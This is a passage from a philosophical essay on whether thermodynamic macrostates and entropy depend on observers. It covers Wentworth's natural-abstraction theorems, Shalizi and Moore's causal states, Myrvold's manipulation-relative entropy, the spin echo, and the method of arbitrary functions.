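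This dependence on direction fits the channel-relative view well. A neighbour to the east can receive the cartoon because of where their aerial is, whatever they believe about the house. But it also means that the surviving information is not intrinsic to the house. Wentworth has replaced choosing an instrument with choosing where or when to put one. That choice is much narrower, because every instrument in the same direction has access to the same few signals.

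### Redundant information

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth tries to avoid choosing a sequence. Information that reaches many layers must be recoverable from each of them, so it must exist in many places at once. For example, someone could estimate a gear's rotation speed from any patch of a hundred or so atoms and use it to predict how all the other patches move. They could not estimate the jiggling of a single atom from patches elsewhere in the gear.

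Wentworth turns this into a procedure. We start with the system's variables, for example the positions and velocities of the atoms in each patch. We pick one variable at random, replace its value with a new one drawn from its probabilities given all the others, and repeat this many times. Whatever the final values still reveal about the initial ones is redundant information. The gear's speed survives because the remaining patches always determine how fast the resampled patch has to move.

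A system with two variables behaves like the relay. Suppose a coin and a paper record of how it landed are repeatedly replaced, each on the basis of the other. If the record is always correct, the original result is preserved indefinitely. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each replacement has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after 100 rounds almost no information about the original result remains.

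Wentworth argues that the redundant information includes everything that any sequence of non-overlapping nested blankets could carry to the limit. A quantity that reaches all the distant layers can be computed from each layer separately, so deleting a variable in one layer does not remove the quantity from the others. Chan and colleagues give a similar sketch but are not certain it can be turned into a proof. Wentworth's version also relies on a theorem that the procedure preserves the system's local structure, and he has since told them that his proof of that theorem is incorrect.

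Even if the argument works, it avoids choosing a direction only by pooling the information from all of them. For the house, the redundant information would include both the cartoon and the heart rates, which is more than the neighbour to the east receives. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes the broadcast as an abstraction localised to the cone of air the signal passes through, just as the gear's speed is localised to the gear. A complete description would therefore have to specify both what each piece of redundant information is and where it is available.

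### What the redundancy version still assumes

The procedure's result can depend heavily on which variables it is given. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with two particles that are always on the same side of the origin. To put numbers on their example, suppose the particles are at 3 and 1, at 1 and 3, at −1 and −3, or at −3 and −1, with equal probability. Either position then determines the other, so both bits are redundant. But one could instead describe the particles by their midpoint and by the first position minus the second, each of which is 2 or −2. These two quantities are independent, so nothing is redundant.

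Wentworth replied that the local structure of our universe strongly favours one way of dividing it into variables, and that using variables that mix the states of distant patches makes no sense. This is reasonable if abstractions depend on physical channels, because an instrument next to one particle responds to that particle's position, not to the midpoint between particles. However, physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, so Wentworth needs a reason to exclude such descriptions.

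The number of variables also affects how long information lasts. Wentworth considers a stick of unknown length and N independent measurements of it, each with a standard error of σ. One round of the procedure replaces the length and all the measurements, and shifts the average measurement by about σ/√N. After T rounds, the average has drifted by about σ√(T/N). With a million measurements and a standard error of 1 millimetre, the drift is about 0.01 millimetres after 100 rounds and 10 millimetres after 100 million.

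So the length survives if the number of measurements grows faster than the number of rounds, and disappears if the rounds grow faster. Wentworth leaves this problem to a mathematician. A comment on the post adds that if the number of variables is infinite from the start, the amount of redundant information may often be infinite too, so it would have no small summary.

The same commenter objects that redrawing a variable at random seems to depend on an observer, since there is probably no real randomness in the universe. Wentworth, answering someone else, describes the mathematics as done in a "God's eye" model that contains the agents. The probabilities then don't belong to any particular agent, but this doesn't explain where they come from.

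### How much the theorem establishes

One commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* summarizes it, in deliberately uncharitable terms, as saying that it is enough to keep the probabilities Pr(M₀ | Mₙ) to predict M₀ from Mₙ, and that these probabilities stop changing in the long run. The commenter calls the first claim a tautology and takes the second to mean only that information loss can't continue forever.

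This is a fair description of the mathematics. Wentworth values the theorem as a guide to where to look. It is much easier to search for quantities that neighbouring layers share than to calculate the joint probabilities of things far apart. But the theorem gives no general method for finding those quantities, as the commenter also notes. Wentworth reported in 2022 that an attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, had basically failed.

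The theorem also doesn't imply that the surviving information is simple. A temperature is one number, but fₙ is in general a probability distribution over every possible state of M₀. A system that preserves every detail satisfies the theorem just as well as one that preserves only its energy. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called it "basically proven" that a much lower-dimensional summary is enough to predict distant things in most physical systems, but admitted that the proofs did not yet address dimension. Chan and colleagues object that low dimension was the whole point of the claim. They find the claim plausible, but think its support comes from intuition and examples rather than the theorems. Wentworth later agreed that he had put it too strongly.

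The uncharitable commenter also notices that the theorem provides summaries only of the distant layers, each sufficient for inferring M₀. An abstraction of a toaster should instead summarise the toaster well enough to predict distant things. This matters for macrostates because only a summary of M₀ can sort the microstates of M₀ into groups.

When M₀ has finitely many states, the gap can easily be closed by grouping together states whose probabilities for Mₙ become indistinguishable as n grows. The difference between two states' probabilities never increases from one layer to the next, so it approaches a limit, and the groups form a partition. For large n, knowing the group predicts Mₙ almost as well as knowing the exact state. This is close to Shalizi and Moore's construction, with distant layers in place of future readings. In the toy gas, this grouping again produces "even" and "odd".

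Another problem is that mutual information ignores how hard the information is to use. Chan and colleagues consider a function that is easy to compute but prohibitively hard to reverse. Its output contains all the information about its input, yet nobody could work out the input in practice. An isolated classical gas is similar, because it keeps its information in details that no thermometer or piston would respond to. The intervening physics therefore sets an upper limit on what a distant system can receive, and what the system actually receives also depends on how it is coupled to the last layer. Wentworth accepted this criticism and said he had been working on the problem.

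The reliance on infinite distances is more damaging, because it excludes nearly all the abstractions that people use. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would erase the information about it long before it reached another galaxy, so in the limit the speed does not count as an abstraction. Likewise, the bit with a 0.01% error rate loses little information over 100 steps, but in the limit it loses all of it, just as the bit with a 10% error rate does.

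If a message contains one bit of each kind, its information falls from 2 bits to 0.98 within 20 steps, then levels off and is still 0.92 after 100. For practical purposes, the abstraction is the information that remains on this plateau. A theory of ordinary objects would have to explain when such plateaus exist and how long they last. Chan and colleagues ask a related question, whether abstractions come at clearly separate scales or vary continuously. Wentworth agreed that finite distances are the right setting, and later said that extending the theory to them had been harder than he expected.

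## Whether a channel can be specified without mentioning anyone's purposes

A critic of the channel-relative view could say that macrostates might still depend on what people want, even if they don't depend on what people believe. People decide whether to fit a gauge to a gas and whether pressure is worth predicting.

Shalizi and Moore concede part of this. In their story about the black goo, "a mixture of interest and feasibility" determines the first choice of variables. If the readings turn out to need a supplementary variable, experimenters again choose on practical grounds, picking one that is easy to measure or that varies smoothly. Every candidate for the supplementary variable gives the same macrostates when combined with the original readings, but different starting variables generally lead to different macrostates.

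### Beliefs, abilities and goals

Feasibility depends on what a person or device can detect or change, while interest depends on what someone wants to predict or bring about. Both differ from belief, and the toy gas shows how they can vary independently.

Suppose the box's owner has the counter and the tag reader, which together sort the 16 microstates into eight groups. If the owner becomes convinced that the box holds five molecules, a belief has changed, but the instruments still give the same eight groups. If the tag reader breaks, the owner loses an ability, and only the counter's five groups remain. If the owner loses interest in molecule a and leaves the tag reader in a drawer, only a goal has changed.

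The physicist N. G. van Kampen, whom Myrvold (2020) quotes in *The Science of ΘΔᶜˢ*, wrote that the entropy of a mixture depends on whether the observer is "able and willing" to tell its components apart. His example is the engineers who compile entropy tables for steam and ignore the small amount of heavy water in it. Apparent unwillingness like theirs often reflects a limit of the equipment rather than a goal. An ordinary turbine can't separate the two kinds of water, so the tables would be right for the turbine even if the engineers were fascinated by heavy water.

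### Caring about one particle

In a 2024 conversation with Wentworth, the alignment researcher Martín Soto suggested that pressure may be a useful abstraction only because we care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about one particle's position would want a different partition, because learning the pressure would tell them essentially nothing about where that particle is.

Wentworth answered that people can't freely choose which macrostates to track. Their observations determine which microstates they can distinguish, and they can only choose to discard some of that information. Because a gas is chaotic, ordinary measurements are no better than pressure, volume and temperature for predicting where a particle will be much later. Those three variables therefore remain an adequate summary, whatever the person wants to know.

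This is right about wishes, because wanting to know the particle's path doesn't make the instruments any better. In ordinary air a molecule travels almost 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so each collision multiplies a small error in where it strikes another molecule by a few hundred. An error the width of a proton exceeds the width of a molecule after about three collisions, in less than a billionth of a second.

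But the reply establishes less than it seems to. After a long time in a closed box, the particle is about equally likely to be anywhere in it, so predicting its position requires only the box's size and shape, not the pressure or temperature. Wentworth allowed an exception for quantities that nobody can predict, such as the tenth most significant bit of the particle's position, for which the best summary is an empty one. That exception seems to cover Soto's example once someone knows the box's size and shape. Pressure, volume and temperature are still sufficient, but they aren't the smallest sufficient summary, which is what Shalizi and Moore's method is meant to find.

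Soto's point also holds over shorter times. A molecule's exact path is unpredictable, but in still air it takes around a minute to wander across a litre box, so an instrument that located a tagged molecule to the nearest centimetre would help to predict its position several seconds later. Similarly, in the toy gas, the probability that molecule a is on the side the tag reader last showed is 75% after one tick, 62.5% after two and 51.6% after five. Wentworth was talking about much later times, so this doesn't contradict the reply, but it shows how much a measurement's predictive value depends on the instrument and on how far ahead someone wants to predict.

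Soto then distinguished two kinds of summary, and Wentworth accepted the distinction. A summary of everything a person's senses reveal depends on those senses, which instruments can extend, while a summary of whatever bears on one chosen variable also depends on the choice of variable, and so possibly on goals. The second choice is easy to miss in Shalizi and Moore's construction because their observation function f both supplies the data and is the thing to predict.

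### Thermodynamics relative to a set of operations

Myrvold moves the emphasis from what people observe to what they can do. He keeps Maxwell's hyphen in "thermo-dynamics" to mark a science of how physical systems respond to manipulation. Investigators treat a variable as manipulable when they take its value as given from outside and consider a range of alternatives. The variable need not be one that people can control. Climate modellers, for example, treat volcanic emissions this way.

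A theory of this kind specifies a system and a set M of manipulations. Suppose that a manipulation takes the system from state a to state b, and that along the way the system absorbs heat Qᵢ from a reservoir at temperature Tᵢ. Myrvold defines the entropy difference as

S_M(a → b) = the least upper bound of Σ Qᵢ/Tᵢ over all manipulations in M that lead from a to b.

For example, suppose a mole of ideal gas at 25 °C doubles its volume. If the gas rushes into an empty chamber, it absorbs no heat and the sum is zero. If it slowly pushes a piston while in contact with a reservoir, it absorbs 1,718 joules and the sum is 5.76 J/K. If M contains both processes, the bound is 5.76 J/K, the textbook value. If M contained only the expansion into the empty chamber, the bound would be zero.

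The second law becomes S_M(a → a) ≤ 0, so no cycle gives a positive sum. When every pair of states can also be connected reversibly, S_M is the difference between two values of an entropy function, as in the textbooks.

Under this definition, merely detecting the difference between two gases, as with the box on a pivot, creates no entropy of mixing. Paint is a more everyday example, since probably no two of the blobs suspended in it have exactly the same number of atoms. If every physical difference counted, sliding a partition in and out of a tin of paint could change its entropy. Myrvold answers that the entropy stays the same unless M includes some way of handling each blob differently.

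The set M also determines which states count as equivalent. Two states are equivalent if every manipulation in M would give the same expected work and heat for both. Consider a gas that has just expanded from one half of its box and another that has filled its box for a long time. Pistons and heat reservoirs can't tell them apart. Now add an imaginary operation that reverses every molecule's velocity. The gas that has just expanded would retreat into its original half, and the other would almost certainly stay spread out. Relative to this larger set, the expansion never raised the entropy, because the new operation can undo it without any exchange of heat. (Even so, Myrvold proves that no engine using the operation could beat the usual limit on efficiency.)

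Purposes come in when someone chooses M, the set of operations. Myrvold acknowledges that in fundamental physics no variable is labelled manipulable, so the label has to be added. But M can include operations far beyond human skill, so it isn't a list of anyone's wishes or even actual abilities. Once M is fixed, the system's response is a matter of physics. Myrvold thinks people call an entropy defined relative to M subjective because they assume that anything that doesn't belong to a system in itself must be subjective. This reply is convincing about the value of the entropy, but it gives no reason to consider one set of operations rather than another.

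### Relative without being subjective

Maxwell thought that the difference between heat and work exists only for beings that can control some forms of energy and not others. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, take this as a charge that thermodynamics is anthropocentric, in that it would look different to a different kind of creature. If thermodynamics depended on technology, the problem would be worse, because technology changes much faster than human bodies do.

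They answer that physicists can derive the difference between heat and work from quantum mechanics. Roughly, work is the change in a system's energy caused by a change in its own Hamiltonian, and heat is the change caused by its interaction with an environment. The derivation needs no human observer, but it does need a boundary between the system and its environment, and something outside the description, such as a moving piston, to change the Hamiltonian. So it seems to rely on treating outside variables much as Myrvold does.

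Robertson and Prunkl also point out that experimenters can now manipulate individual molecules, which Maxwell could not, yet the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed. The second law, understood as a limit on that efficiency, therefore never depended on people's inability to manipulate molecules. One possible reason is Landauer's principle, that resetting one bit of memory raises the entropy of its surroundings by at least k ln 2, although philosophers dispute the proofs of it.

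Entropy still depends on the resources available. If Alice has membranes that can separate two gases and Bob doesn't, mixing the gases raises the entropy for Alice but not for Bob. Robertson and Prunkl compare this with special relativity, in which the time between two events depends on the frame of reference. Everyone agrees on its length in any given frame, so it is relative without being subjective. They conclude that thermodynamic quantities can be less fundamental than others but just as objective.

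The comparison to frames of reference works as far as beliefs are concerned, since Bob can agree that Alice's membranes would yield work. But physicists can convert between frames in both directions without losing information, whereas Bob's description omits which gas is where and so doesn't determine Alice's. The best reason to use Bob's description despite this omission is that it correctly predicts what an engine with his piston will do.

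*The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (te Vrugt, 2020) raises a related complaint, that the increase of entropy is a physical effect and so shouldn't depend on how good our microscopes are. In *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, Robertson (2018) traces this problem to the usual justification for coarse-graining, which appeals to imprecise measurement. Robertson would instead justify a coarse-graining by showing that the variables it keeps obey an equation of their own, without the discarded details. This justification doesn't refer to people, but the toy gas's counter and tag reader both pass its test, so it narrows the choice of variables without settling it. *Quantum coarse-grained entropy and thermodynamics* (2017) lets observers choose whichever measurements suit the physical situation they want to describe.

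The answer to the complaint about microscopes is the same as for the Whifnium piston. A better microscope adds another entropy, but it doesn't change the entropy relative to an ordinary piston or the rate at which coffee cools.

### The spin echo

Velocity reversal is imaginary for a gas, but physicists routinely do something similar with atomic nuclei. Many nuclei behave like tiny magnets, called spins. In a magnetic field, a spin that doesn't point along the field circles around it, and it circles faster where the field is stronger. Experimenters can detect only the total magnetisation of all the spins, and they can act only with fields that turn all the spins together. Balian describes the original experiment, which Erwin Hahn performed on liquids:

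1. A magnetic field lines up nearly all the spins at low temperature.
2. A brief pulse turns them by 90 degrees, so that they all point along a direction x, at right angles to the field. They begin to circle together.
3. The field is slightly uneven, so some spins circle faster than others. They fan out until their total magnetisation is zero.
4. After a time τ, another pulse turns every spin by 180 degrees about x. A spin that was ahead by some angle is now behind by the same angle.
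5. The faster spins catch up. At time 2τ all the spins point the same way again, and the magnetisation returns. This is the echo.

Take four spins with τ equal to one millisecond, and measure their angles from the direction of the slowest.

| Extra speed (degrees per millisecond) | Angle at 1 ms | Angle just after the pulse | Angle at 2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 90 | 90° | −90° | 0° |
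| 180 | 180° | −180° | 0° |
| 270 | 270° | −270° | 0° |

After one millisecond, the spins point in four evenly spaced directions and cancel out. Suppose a second sample has the same four directions distributed differently among the spins, which are at 90°, 0°, 270° and 180° in the order the table lists them. After the pulse and another millisecond, they are at −90°, 90°, −90° and 90°, and still cancel. A coil that detects magnetisation reads zero for both samples before the pulse, but only the first produces an echo. The samples differ in how each spin's direction correlates with the strength of the field at its location.

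Relative to the magnetisation alone, the first sample's entropy rises from zero to its maximum and then falls back to zero. But if the available operations include the 180-degree pulse, the two samples were never equivalent. Grad likewise concluded in 1961 that different entropies suit people who have the equipment and people who don't.

Philosophers have argued about whether the experiment discredits coarse-graining. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* reports Ridderbos and Redhead's objection that the coarse-grained entropy is still at its maximum when the echo appears, which makes the echo "completely miraculous". David Lavis replied that one should follow the full distribution through the experiment and coarse-grain only at the moment of interest. The entropy then falls as the echo forms. Coarse-graining at every step would give a different answer,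 because it would erase the correlations that produce the echo. Lavis does not find the fall alarming, because the experimenters have skilfully prepared one of the rare states that go from high entropy to low.

Anastopoulos and Savvidou (2010), in *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes*, deny that the entropy falls at all. Their macrostates include the correlations between spin and position, so the fanning out leaves the entropy unchanged and only dissipation raises it. They present this as the proper thermodynamic treatment. On the channel-relative view, both calculations can be correct, because one is relative to a coil that reads the current magnetisation and the other to apparatus that can also use the correlations.

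The experiment also shows that getting an echo depends on what the experimenter can do, not on what they believe. Balian compares the experimenter to a conjurer who knows that a shuffled pack still has a hidden order, and concludes that entropy and dissipation have a subjective aspect at the microscopic level. Knowing the sample's history helps someone plan the experiment. But the same pulse works on every spin, so a timer could fire it without anyone knowing the field at any particular place. Someone who wrongly thought the sample was in equilibrium would still get an echo if they applied the pulse, and even knowing the sample's whole history wouldn't produce one without a pulse generator.

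The apparatus doesn't need access to individual spins either. *The spin-echo system reconsidered* (Lavis 2004) stresses that it works by macroscopic means, and argues that the reason for coarse-graining was never an inability to do finer experiments. Balian describes a more surprising version in solids, where the magnetisation disappears because the spins interact with one another, much as molecules collide in a gas. The original order passes into correlations among large numbers of spins. A sequence of pulses and fields called a "magic sandwich" effectively makes these interactions run backwards at half speed, and the magnetisation returns. This loss would have seemed permanent before anyone devised the sequence, and the invention changed what people could do without changing the solid.

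### Observers as physical systems

In *The Road to Maxwell's Demon* (2012), Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker treat the observer as one more physical system. They say that macrostates are relative to an observer, but that this relativity is "an objective fact about the physical correlations" between the observer and the world (quoted in the slides for Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó's talk *On the emergence of macrostates*). This is close to Rovelli's account of couplings, except that it uses correlated states where Rovelli uses an interaction Hamiltonian.

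In *How macrostates come about?*, Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó define a system's macrostates as groups of its microstates that match groups of the observer's microstates one to one. Physical conditions determine the match by allowing only some pairs of observer and system microstates to occur together.

Suppose the toy gas's counter has a pointer with five positions. Of the 80 combinations of pointer position and microstate, only the 16 in which the pointer shows the correct count can occur, so the gas has five macrostates relative to the pointer. If the pointer sometimes shows 3 when the count is 2, the groups for 2 and 3 merge, leaving four. If every reading can be too high or too low by one, neighbouring groups overlap, and all 16 microstates merge into one useless group. Real instruments make such errors, so Gömöri and colleagues also suggest a weaker definition that requires only reliable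 statistical inference from the observer to the system.

Hemmo and Shenker distinguish two features of macrostates, that an observer can tell them apart and that they obey regularities such as the gas laws. They regard the overlap as a contingent fact about human beings. Gömöri and colleagues agree, because what an instrument distinguishes depends on its interaction with the gas, while the regularities depend on interactions within the gas. In the toy gas, each feature occurs without the other. The alarm's readings are not Markovian, and no ordinary instrument would detect the perfectly regular alternation between even and odd numbers.

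In a chain of instruments, one instrument's output may also vary too little for the next to detect. If a thermometer's mercury moved by only a thousandth of a millimetre per degree, its level would still be correlated with the gas's temperature, but nobody could see the change. Gömöri and colleagues go further and imagine a world in which the gas laws hold but none of the effects that thermometers rely on exist. Temperature would then appear in the laws without being a macrostate. Losing thermometers would not be enough for this, though, because anyone who knew the amount of gas could still distinguish temperatures by measuring its pressure and volume and applying the gas law.

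The overlap can be contingent and still have an explanation. In the conversation with Wentworth, Soto suggested that evolved creatures tend to have goals about things they can detect, because a mechanism for pursuing an undetectable goal would be useless. If so, evolution has already fitted many of our goals to our channels.

### Replacing the person with a thermostat or a bacterium

The table summarises what each account lets macrostates or entropy depend on.

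| Account | Beliefs | Abilities | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalizi and Moore | No | Yes | Yes, in choosing the first variables |
| Wentworth, after Soto's questions | No | Yes | Possibly, if the summary is for one chosen variable |
| Myrvold | No, but leaves the meaning of probability open | Only as a list of operations, which nobody need be able to perform | Only in choosing the list |
| Robertson and Prunkl | No | Yes, as physical resources | No separate role |
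| Hemmo and Shenker | No | Yes, as physical correlations | No separate role |
| Balian | Yes | Yes | No separate role |

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the air warms and breaks an electrical contact at, say, 20 °C. Hemmo and Shenker's account applies to it directly, since their observer can be any suitably correlated system. Shalizi and Moore's account also applies, because the contact is either open or closed and the sequence of those readings has causal states even though the thermostat predicts nothing. The thermostat will never add instruments to improve the predictions, as a person might, but that difference affects only which readings exist in future.

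On Myrvold's account, the thermostat's operations might be switching a heater on and off. The thermostat has no interest in work, but that doesn't change how much work a given set of operations could extract. Robertson and Prunkl's account still applies for the same reason, and they explicitly allow agents that aren't human. Balian's account doesn't apply, because a thermostat has no knowledge for his probabilities to describe, unless "knowledge" means only a physical record.

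A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a better test of Soto's point, because it has something like a goal. Its receptors supply the data, and the target is the amount of sugar it will meet a few seconds later. That target can be described without mentioning a goal, as the rate at which sugar will reach the receptors. The single particle can be treated the same way, by replacing the person who cares where it is with a detector that clicks if it reaches one corner of the box. Physical facts determine which present readings help to predict a click ten seconds later, even if nobody is listening. A summary that depends on a goal can therefore be redescribed as one that depends on two channels, one for the data and a later one for the target.

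The critic might answer that engineers design thermostats for a purpose and that natural selection has given bacteria something similar. A pebble in the sun has no purpose of either kind. How much it warms depends on how much energy it absorbs, so many different arrangements of the incoming light have the same effect on its temperature. But the pebble has other variables too, such as its weight, its shape and the states of its atoms, and each responds to different things. A thermostat's heater picks out one variable by responding only to whether the contact is open. Nothing does that for the pebble, so whoever describes it has to say which variable they mean. Their reasons for choosing it may be personal, but those reasons don't change which features of the sunlight the variable responds to.

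## Whether the probabilities bring beliefs back in

A channel can sort a gas's microstates into groups whatever anyone believes or wants, but it doesn't determine how probable each microstate is. Several quantities in the channel-relative accounts also depend on those probabilities. If the toy gas's 16 microstates are equally likely, the counter gives 2.03 bits of information about the microstate. If each molecule is on the left with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the same counter gives 1.16 bits.

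If the 0.9 is just someone's opinion, so is the 1.16. Mutual information would then depend on beliefs, and so would Wentworth's information at a distance, which builds on it. A critic could conclude that the channel-relative view has only moved the beliefs from the groups to the probabilities.

This criticism doesn't apply to the partition and the Boltzmann entropy, because they depend only on the groups and their sizes. Causal states are more open to it. On the ring of six positions, the odd-even instrument has the same two causal states for any starting probabilities that allow both odd and even positions. But if the system starts on an even position 90% of the time, the statistical complexity falls from 1 bit to 0.47.

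We can't realistically do without probabilities. Ismael (2009), in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, argues that even a deterministic theory can't be used for prediction without a probability measure over the physically possible trajectories. The laws determine only where each starting point leads, so the measure is needed to specify which starting points to expect.

### Shalizi and Moore against maximum entropy

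Shalizi and Moore assume that they can treat a mechanical system statistically, on the grounds that their observations are coarse-grained. They decline to justify this as Jaynes does, by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the data. One of their reasons is a result by the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari, who showed that maximum-entropy distributions are those that minimise the statistical dependence between variables.

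In the toy gas with an average of one molecule on the left, for instance, the distribution that always puts exactly one molecule there has an entropy of 2 bits, while the maximum-entropy distribution has 3.25. The difference of 1.25 bits measures the dependence between the molecules in the first distribution, where finding a on the left reveals that b, c and d are on the right. In the maximum-entropy distribution, the molecules are independent.

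Shalizi and Moore argue that if real distributions do evolve towards minimal dependence, that is "surely just a contingent fact about the dynamics" and not a principle of inference. The toy gas supports them, because with random hopping its distribution never reaches minimal dependence. If the gas starts with one molecule on the left, the number there keeps alternating between odd and even, so at any tick the sides of three molecules determine the side of the fourth. In the long run, one bit of dependence remains. A Jaynesian could include in the data whether the number is odd or even, but only someone who already understood the dynamics would know to do so.

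Maximum entropy also needs a choice of variables when the possibilities form a continuum. Myrvold (2014), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, treats maximum entropy as a version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to equal possibilities, and asks what makes possibilities equal. Suppose we know only that a particle's speed is below some limit. The chance that it is moving at less than half the limit is 1/2 if all speeds are equally likely, but 1/4 if all kinetic energies are equally likely.

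Shalizi and Moore expect a better justification to come from ergodic theory, which studies how systems explore their phase space over time. They mention work on how quickly a few large-scale quantities can stop depending on a system's starting details, even when the complete microstate still depends on them. They add the philosophical assumption that the world's initial conditions are "generic". This is more a suggestion than an argument, and it raises the question of what makes some initial conditions generic and others special.

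### Uncertainty in a deterministic world

Daniel Filan pressed Wentworth on the same problem in the AXRP interview. Filan accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which physics is deterministic, and asked how anything in such a world could be uncertain.

Wentworth began with the example of chaos in colliding billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction, so a tiny initial uncertainty soon leaves the balls' positions completely unknown. Filan asked why there would be any initial uncertainty, and Wentworth answered that instruments have limited precision. Someone with a ruler can judge a ball's position to perhaps a tenth of a millimetre, and would get the same reading if the ball were a nanometre further along.

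Filan objected that in many-worlds physics two different states never evolve into the same state, and asked where a many-to-one map would then come from. Wentworth replied that the map runs from the state of the balls to the observations, not from the balls' present state to their future state. This map is the same as Shalizi and Moore's observation function, and it is compatible with determinism.

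Filan then raised a harder objection. In a chaotic world, the balls in effect measure one another's starting positions extremely well. An observer is also a physical system, so Filan asked why it doesn't do as well as the balls. Wentworth answered that chaos makes things sensitive only to particular combinations of details. Suppose the first ten binary digits of a system's state depend on one more digit of the starting state at each step. After 100 steps they depend on 110 digits, but they can still hold only ten bits of information.

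Wentworth added that a person's atoms can't encode both their own states and those of all the other atoms in the universe, unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure. Filan wondered whether the universe's low-entropy beginning might be easy to encode, but they didn't pursue the idea. A low-entropy beginning wouldn't be enough, because even a low-entropy macrostate contains an enormous number of microstates.

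Limited precision, the many-to-one map and the observer's small size all explain why information is missing. They apply to a thermostat as much as to a person, so this part of the account doesn't depend on beliefs. But they don't supply probabilities. If a ruler shows that a ball is between 10.0 and 10.1 millimetres from the cushion, nothing about the ruler makes the two halves of that range equally likely.

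Wentworth suggested a way to estimate the mutual information between Filan and the balls. Filan could guess where the balls are, someone else could measure their positions to the nearest nanometre, and the two could be compared. However, this relies on the probabilities implied by Filan's guesses, and those probabilities are beliefs. One could replace the guesses with ruler readings and count how often each reading occurs with each precise position. The probabilities would then be frequencies, but someone would still have to choose which trials to count.

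Later in the interview, Wentworth returned to maximum entropy through the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. The theorem concerns repeated measurements of the same thing, and when a summary of fixed size can keep all the relevant information, however many measurements there are. For measurements with normally distributed errors, the mean and standard deviation are enough. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, such summaries exist only for a family of distributions that maximise entropy given certain averages. Wentworth has extended it to networks of causes and effects and concludes that abstraction should use these distributions. Small summaries would be impossible without them, which is a good reason to hope that the world has such distributions but isn't evidence that it does.

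That leaves chaos, which does affect probabilities, though only by transforming earlier ones.

### Doubling a number

The simplest system like the one Wentworth described takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and keeps the fractional part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. Suppose an instrument shows only the first digit, which is 1 if the number is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If someone takes a reading before each doubling, the kth reading is the kth binary digit of the starting number.

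Suppose the starting number has probability density 2x, so that numbers near 1 are more likely than numbers near 0. The first reading is 1 with probability 0.75, the area under the density between 1/2 and 1. For the kth reading, we can divide the line into 2ᵏ intervals of width w = 2⁻ᵏ, in which the kth digit is alternately 0 and 1. The density rises by 2w from any point to the corresponding point in the next interval, so each "1" interval has 2w² more probability than the "0" interval before it. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ such pairs, so the total excess is

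2ᵏ⁻¹ × 2 × 2⁻²ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ.

The probability that the kth reading is 1 is therefore 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Someone who began with the opposite opinion, a density of 2 − 2x, would get 1/2 − 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

| Reading | Probability of 1, starting density 2x | Probability of 1, starting density 2 − 2x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.125 |
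| 5th | 0.5156 | 0.4844 | 0.0313 |
| 10th | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 0.001 |

The two people still disagree just as much about the starting number, but this makes almost no difference to what they expect from the tenth reading.

The causal states still depend on the starting density. If the density is uniform, the readings are like tosses of a fair coin and have one causal state. With a density of 2x, different histories generally give slightly different predictions. After one reading of 1, the chance that the next is also 1 is 0.583, while after nine 1s in a row it is 0.5002. The readings then have infinitely many causal states, which reduce to a few only if we treat nearly equal predictions as the same.

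The result also needs a smoothness assumption. If the starting density never changes by more than L per unit of x, the probability that the kth reading is 1 lies within L/2ᵏ⁺² of 1/2. Without this limit, the convergence can take arbitrarily long. Suppose the density is 2 wherever the tenth digit is 1 and 0 everywhere else. The first nine readings then behave like fair coin tosses, but the tenth is certain to be 1. If an apparatus always starts at exactly 1/7, which is 0.001001… in binary, there is no density and the readings repeat 0, 0, 1 forever.

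### The method of arbitrary functions

Henri Poincaré applied the same reasoning to roulette. A slightly faster spin takes the wheel to the next wedge, so any small range of speeds contains about as many that lead to red as to black. People with different opinions about how fast the croupier spins the wheel should therefore agree that red has a probability of about 1/2, unless they think the croupier can control the speed very precisely. Mathematicians call this the method of arbitrary functions.

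In the doubling example the final probabilities are uniform, as the principle of indifference would suggest, but this is peculiar to doubling. Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, describe a device of Myrvold's in which a ball repeatedly moves vertically from a diagonal line to a parabola, then horizontally back to the diagonal. If the parabola is y = 4x(1 − x), the ball ends up in the outer tenths of the line 41% of the time, although they are only 20% of its length. This requires only a tiny uncertainty at the start. If the hand that places the ball shakes by a nanometre, 32 steps are enough to make the ball more likely to be in one particular zone than in another twice as large.

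De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, correctly denies that any of this makes probabilities objective. The method is a theorem about how one set of probabilities determines another. The probabilities of red and black are someone's beliefs if the probabilities of the starting speeds are, and frequencies if those are frequencies.

De Canson also argues that the dynamics play no special role, because the theorem applies to any suitable way of grouping starting points. An instrument that read the tenth binary digit directly, with no doubling, would also show 1 with probability 0.5005. This counts against the idea that objectivity comes from the dynamics, but it fits the channel-relative view well. The probabilities settle down because of the whole map from starting states to readings, and that map is a measurement channel. The dynamics matter in practice because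 ordinary instruments can read the first digit of a quantity but not the tenth or the hundredth.

De Canson's last objection is that robustness isn't objectivity, since the outcomes of a chaotic system are objective even though they are highly sensitive to initial conditions. That seems correct about the meaning of "objectivity". But the critic worried that the account's predictions would change with people's beliefs, and robustness limits how much they can change. In the doubling example, the probabilities are stable because each individual outcome is so sensitive.

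### Where the starting probabilities could come from

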